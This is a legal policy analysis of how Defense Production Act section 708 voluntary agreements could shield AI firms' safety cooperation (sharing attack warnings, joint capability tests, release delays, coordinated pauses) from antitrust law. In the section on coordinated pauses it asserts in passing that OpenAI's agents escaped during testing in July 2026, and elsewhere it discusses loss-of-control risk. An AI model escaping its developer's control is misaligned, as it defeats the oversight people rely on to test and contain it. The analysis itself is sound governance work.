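The DPA Modernization Act would extend the temporary provisions to September 30, 2031, but the definitions would still be temporary. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. As of August, it had no Senate companion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published similar text as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, which could be a quicker way to pass the changes.

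The bill would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. That would strengthen the case for an agreement on biological risks, because a sponsor would not have to show that the danger came from terrorists. It would do little to support agreements on cyberattacks or loss of control. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the committee of officials that coordinates the DPA. The subcommittee would study how such technology affects activities essential to national defense and how it could improve efficiency and fill supply gaps. This confirms that members of Congress connect AI with national defense, but mostly as a way to support it.

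As introduced in February, the bill would also make section 708 faster to use and less closely supervised. The sponsor would still have to consult the Attorney General and the FTC before talking to industry, but would no longer have to do so at least ten days in advance. The bill would delete subsections (e)(2) and (e)(3), which contain the thirty-day wait for new rules and the safeguards for development meetings, including the transcript requirement.

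FEMA's existing rules would still require most of these safeguards until someone replaced them, and the bill would not remove the separate rules for meetings under an approved agreement. AI firms might welcome a quicker start, but they should be more cautious about losing the transcript, which could be their best evidence that they discussed only what the government had asked them to.

The introduced bill would also allow a civil action "challenging an action taken under this Act" only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. This clause clearly covers a suit against the sponsor. It might also cover subscribers' suits against AI firms for damages, since the firms would also say they had acted under the DPA. But an appeals court does not hold jury trials, so Congress probably did not mean to send class actions there. The clause conflicts with subsection (m), which lets the district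 court in Washington order the release of meeting records.

The final law may not include these changes to section 708 and to the courts. The text that the U.S. House printed on April 15 replaced everything in the introduced bill after its opening words. A sponsor planning an AI agreement for 2027 would need to check the final wording before choosing a procedure.

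## Four AI safety plans tested against section 708

Suppose the President has found that frontier AI may pose a direct threat to the national defense, and the Secretary of Commerce has agreed to sponsor a voluntary agreement under FEMA's rules. The Attorney General must still make the necessity finding. The Secretary must write terms a court could apply, bring in a representative group of firms and supervise them.

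AI firms might want protection for sharing warnings, testing models together, setting common conditions for release, or pausing, in rising order of risk to competition. The mildest plans may not qualify, because if firms can already exchange warnings lawfully, the Attorney General could conclude that they do not need an agreement. The firms would answer that their lawyers will not let them exchange warnings without one. The pandemic agreement supports their answer, because the Attorney General found that agreement necessary in July 2020 even though several large medical distributors had held business review letters since April.

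### Sharing warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities

If a firm notices hundreds of new accounts sending prompts that seem designed to copy its model, it could send other firms the accounts' network origins, behavior patterns and "hashed" prompts, which are scrambled so recipients can recognize a match without reading the original. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, has suggested sharing this kind of data, according to Just Security.

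Alternatively, each firm could report to the Commerce Department, which would then warn the others. This does less harm to competition because rivals do not speak to one another. But it is slower, and an attacker blocked by one firm can move to another the same day. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects some exchanges between companies but, according to a Just Security article, does not cover the present AI risks. The Attorney General could therefore reasonably find that firms need to share signs of an attack directly.

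Warnings about dangerous capabilities are usually less urgent than warnings about attacks. If a firm finds that its unreleased model can break into hospital networks, its rivals need to know what to test for, but the department could tell them without naming the firm or describing the model. A careful Attorney General would probably let firms share information about attacks directly but require most capability warnings to go through officials.

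The text should list the data that firms may share, leaving out prices, customer names and planned release dates. If the firms also want to block the same accounts, the text has to include that, because an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer may be an illegal boycott.

The Frontier Model Forum would be too narrow a group because its members include no startups and not SpaceXAI. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) lists Nvidia and SpaceX among the signatories of the September accord. Adding those two to the Forum's members would give a starting group of eight. The sponsor would still need to add some smaller developers.

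Supervision would take fairly little work. An official could receive a copy of every message and review a sample each week. The plan could authorize messages in a fixed format, so firms would need a formal meeting only to change the format.

### Testing models to a common standard

Firms could also agree on tests for a particular danger, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and run them on one another's unreleased models. Each firm would still decide alone whether to release its model.

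In May 2026 large technology companies agreed to share models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that assesses risks such as cyberattack and misuse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. This gives the government an alternative to having competitors examine one another's work, if CAISI can run the same tests on each model separately.

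However, there is no agreed set of tests for CAISI to run. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, found that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Under the framework, CAISI would develop these methods later with the firms it evaluates. If that requires the firms' researchers to work together, a voluntary agreement has a clear purpose. The Attorney General could more easily justify an agreement to design tests jointly than one to run them jointly, since CAISI can run a finished test itself.

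Firms could instead use the research statute, which would probably cover jointly designed tests, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). But the statute guarantees rule-of-reason review only for firms making or performing a contract, and it still leaves them open to lawsuits. The Attorney General would have to decide whether fear of those lawsuits is enough to make a voluntary agreement necessary. It probably is if that fear has led firms to refuse to cooperate, but officials should ask for evidence.

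A firm that helps write a test may favor one that its own model passes or that a smaller rival cannot afford. The text should therefore give CAISI the final decision on each test. It should also specify the capability tested, the models covered, who runs the test and who sees the results.

The group should include developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A test designed for closed models may assume that the developer can monitor users and block misuse, which open-weight developers cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

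Officials would need enough expertise to recognize a bad test and enough computing power to reproduce some results. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That budget would cover much more than supervising an agreement, but a sponsor with only a few lawyers could not supervise one.

### Agreeing on conditions for release

Firms might agree not to release any model with strong hacking abilities until the government has had 60 days to examine it. A 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review, and officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Just Security. A firm that gave the government 90 days could lose customers to a rival that gave it 30. If all the firms accepted the same period, they could give the government more time without that disadvantage.

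The Attorney General would have to explain why officials could not obtain the same promise from each firm separately. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the government was already negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. The government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, and it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. Officials can evidently delay a release, at least briefly, without an agreement among competitors.

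A firm may accept a long review only if it knows its rivals have accepted one too. But if officials tell each firm what the others have promised, a plaintiff could argue that the separate promises amount to a single agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same proposal from a theater chain, knowing that the others had received it. Section 708 could protect firms that exchanged such promises through the sponsor.

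A minimum review period does less harm to competition than a common release date, because the firm that finishes first can still release first. The agreement should set a maximum length for the review, allow urgent security updates, name the official who decides whether a model has met the conditions, and give no firm a vote on a rival's release.

A fixed delay is hardest on a startup with one product, so the delay should apply only to models above a stated capability level. The agreement should include the current leaders and every other firm likely to reach that level during its term.

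Active supervision would require officials to examine each model and record a decision, rather than simply let the review period run out.

### The coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme is a useful model for a pause because it starts with a failed test and has a way to end. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
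2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. Developers analyze the dangerous capability and add safeguards.
5. They resume work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Under voluntary pausing, developers face public pressure to pause but make no promise to do so. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another. In the mutual auditor version, each developer contracts separately with the same outside evaluator and promises to pause when the evaluator reports a failure at any of them. In the last version, the law requires the pause.

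Firms do not need section 708 for a pause that each chooses alone or that the law requires. They might need it for a pausing agreement or a mutual auditor. Felstead considers the mutual auditor easier to defend than the agreement, because an independent evaluator applying objective tests would help the firms argue that the rule of reason applies. But one firm's failure would still stop another firm's work. CAISI could act as the auditor under section 708, which would also help with active supervision. A private auditor could not replace a supervising official.

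The third step would be the hardest to justify in a necessity finding, because it stops work on models that have failed no test. A less harmful plan would give the other developers two weeks to test their own models for the same capability and would pause only those that fail. Supporters of the broader pause could answer that tests miss things and that a model still in training may be only weeks away from gaining the same capability. Their answer is stronger when officials have just learned that an existing test does not work.

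The Attorney General should also ask whether delaying releases would be enough. A delay might be enough to keep criminals from using a model, but it would not prevent a model from escaping while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A pause in development is therefore easier to justify for loss of control than for misuse.

The Institute for Progress proposes another alternative to a complete stop. When automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, firms would move staff and computing power into safety research, new applications or serving existing customers. Customers would lose less than under a complete stop, and firms would have some use for data centers that would otherwise sit idle. An Attorney General could approve this more easily than a ban on all frontier training.

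According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The text would also have to define a "similar" model, set a maximum length for the pause and identify which safety work may continue. Writing these definitions could take a long time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, the government had not decided which incidents firms must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

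A pause also needs nearly every leading developer to take part, because one that stays out can use the time to catch up. Officials would have to decide when the pause starts and ends, and check that firms have stopped training models. That check requires monitoring the firms' computers, because training, unlike a model's release, isn't publicly visible. The Institute for Progress recommends a consortium to develop the monitoring technology, which suggests that officials do not yet have reliable tools.

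The 1951 lending program is a precedent for restraint, but its committees only advised lenders on particular loans. An Attorney General could probably defend a short pause in a specific activity after CAISI confirms a dangerous result. An open-ended agreement to slow all frontier development would be much harder to defend, because almost any narrower plan would do less harm to competition.

| Plan | Necessity finding | Essential terms | Representative firms | Active supervision |
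|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | Likely for attacks; weaker for capabilities that officials can report | Permitted data; no prices or release dates | Large and small developers, cloud providers | Copies of messages and regular checks |
| Joint testing | Likely for designing tests; less likely for running them | Capability, models covered, access to results | Closed-model and open-weight developers | Experts who approve tests and repeat some results |
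| Release conditions | Possible if separate promises to the government fail | Capability threshold, maximum review, official who decides | All firms likely to reach the threshold | A recorded decision on each model |
| Coordinated pause | Possible if short and triggered by a failed test; unlikely if open-ended | Trigger, activities covered, end date, restart test | Nearly every leading developer | Decisions to stop and restart, and checks on computer use |

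### A calendar for joint testing

Suppose the President makes the threat finding for a joint testing agreement on January 11, 2027. The Secretary of Commerce needs no new delegation or rules. The table gives the number of days from the finding to the completion of each step.

| Step | Statutory minimum | Realistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust agencies consulted and talks with industry approved | 10 | 30 |
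| First public meeting | 17 | 60 |
| Text finished after public comments | 17 | 120 |
| Necessity finding made | 17 | 165 |
| Finding published and agreement in effect | 17 | 180 |
| Plan of action with detailed tests approved | 17 | 300 |

The law would allow approval on January 28, but only if officials and firms finished everything else on the day of the first meeting. A more realistic date is July 10, and the detailed tests would follow on November 7. These estimates are close to the averages for the pandemic and nuclear fuel agreements and their first plans of action. A sponsor could save several months by preparing the agreement and the first plan together.

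AI developers release models much faster than this. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and was preparing a wide release of GPT-5.6 by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). If the company skipped no version numbers, it produced a new version about every two months. Felstead reports that the evaluation organization METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks AI can complete would become almost three times as long before the agreement took effect and more than five times as long before the detailed tests did.

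The agreement should therefore cover types of danger and let officials add tests without starting again. The sponsor can modify an agreement in writing, and the U.S. Code does not expressly require a new necessity finding for every change. But the Energy Department requested one when it revised its nuclear agreement, and the U.S. Department of Justice granted it. A sponsor turning a testing plan into a release restriction should expect to request a new finding too.

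### Open meetings and secret model data

The sponsor could probably justify closing most meetings to protect model data, but closing all of them would make the agreement look like a private cartel. The sponsor could hold public sessions on the rules for choosing tests and closed sessions on the test results.

The required transcript itself creates a security risk, because it would soon put a detailed discussion of how to defeat a model's safeguards in the files of three agencies. Officials should keep those details in a separate secure document and limit the meeting's discussion to what must be decided there.

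Even the notice of a closed meeting could reveal a failed test. If firms normally met every month and officials announced an unscheduled session on biological risks, investors would guess that a model had failed. Weekly meetings, like those of the nuclear consortium, would make a failure less obvious.

### Smaller, open-weight and foreign developers

A pause that binds small developers protects the leaders from competition, but exempting small developers lets them catch up. Felstead notes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The best compromise is probably to exempt firms until their models approach the dangerous capability. Developers near that level should all have to take the same tests, whatever their size, and CAISI should help pay for them.

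Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so their participation would matter most for conditions on release. But they could reasonably object if the larger firms wrote a condition that only a closed model could meet, such as continuous monitoring of users. The sponsor should let them propose another safeguard and have CAISI judge whether it works.

Section 708 does not limit membership to American companies, and the nuclear consortium accepts US companies with foreign owners. A US subsidiary of a European AI developer could join on similar terms. The sponsor is unlikely to invite Chinese developers to meetings about weaknesses in American models, and those developers would have little reason to accept the sponsor's supervision.

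Their absence would limit how long a pause could last. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole estimated that American models lead foreign ones by four to six months. A three-month pause could use up at least half of that lead. The loss might be smaller if American firms also withheld their new models from the public, because Chinese developers would have fewer new outputs to copy.

### When the government withdraws its protection

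The government's power to end an agreement at any time would matter most for a pause, because firms that share warnings or run joint tests can just stop when theirs ends. A pause agreement could require each firm to prepare its own plan in case the government ends the agreement, and to keep that plan secret from its rivals.

This power could also give officials improper influence. A department in a contract dispute with one developer might threaten to terminate the voluntary agreement unless that developer gave way. The sponsor could promise advance notice except in urgent cases, but the statutory power to terminate would remain.

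An exemption might be even less secure. The House Rules Committee posted an amendment in June 2026 under which an AI exemption would not apply if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. It is unclear whether such a determination could apply to earlier conduct. By contrast, terminating an agreement under section 708 removes protection only for later conduct.

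### Suspicion from enforcers and critics

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded to the requests for an exemption at Georgetown University on September 15, 2026. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep out challengers, and concluded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this".

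Ferguson described this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. He had opposed withdrawing the 2000 collaboration guidelines, so he does not object to all cooperation between competitors. He would also have no veto over a voluntary agreement.

Administration officials later took a similar view, calling the AI companies' effort "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Officials might well see Amodei's narrower request for a waiver differently.

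Breaking Defense reported that the same administration wants weapons suppliers to cooperate under section 708, but the Pentagon's goal is to increase missile production, whereas a pause would reduce AI development. The administration would therefore be more likely to support a proposal to share warnings about attacks than one to slow development, especially if the proposal helped prevent China from obtaining American models.

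Some members of Congress have been more receptive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defense bill at one stage in 2026. That shows some support for protecting cooperation, though not for using section 708.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether firms that slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another argued the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. At least one respondent favored an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

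The Chamber published selected answers without saying how many experts took part, and it did not mention section 708 in its question. Part of the legal objection does not apply to section 708, because Congress has already allowed some harm to competition for the sake of national defense. The practical objection that officials may be poor judges of which harm is necessary still applies.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also doubts that firms need an exemption for much of their collective safety work. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for it than the debate suggests. An Attorney General who agreed with Miller might reject the milder plans as unnecessary.

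### The firms' reply

The firms can answer that a pause would cost them money. Felstead observes that Anthropic's offer to pause covers its most important and lucrative products. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a leading firm can also benefit from a pause that preserves its lead.

The employees who signed the July petition share the chief executives' concern about safety, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic had also asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on safety coordination under existing antitrust law, a much smaller request than an exemption.

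Section 708 would let the firms answer some of the criticism, because officials would control the meetings and outsiders could object to the terms. A voluntary agreement would not impose regulations on new competitors, although Congress or an agency might later turn the agreement's standards into rules.

People interested in AI governance have noticed that section 708 might protect a pause, but no official or frontier AI firm appears to have publicly proposed using it for AI safety. Felstead's June 2026 article on a lawful pause does not mention section 708, and neither does the Just Security article arguing for new legislation. Axios reported in July that Trump had not invoked the DPA for AI and that the administration preferred to call its AI measures voluntary. If he changed his mind, he could direct the Attorney General and the FTC to help form an agreement, as he did for nuclear fuel.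 Such an order would probably matter more than Ferguson's opinion.
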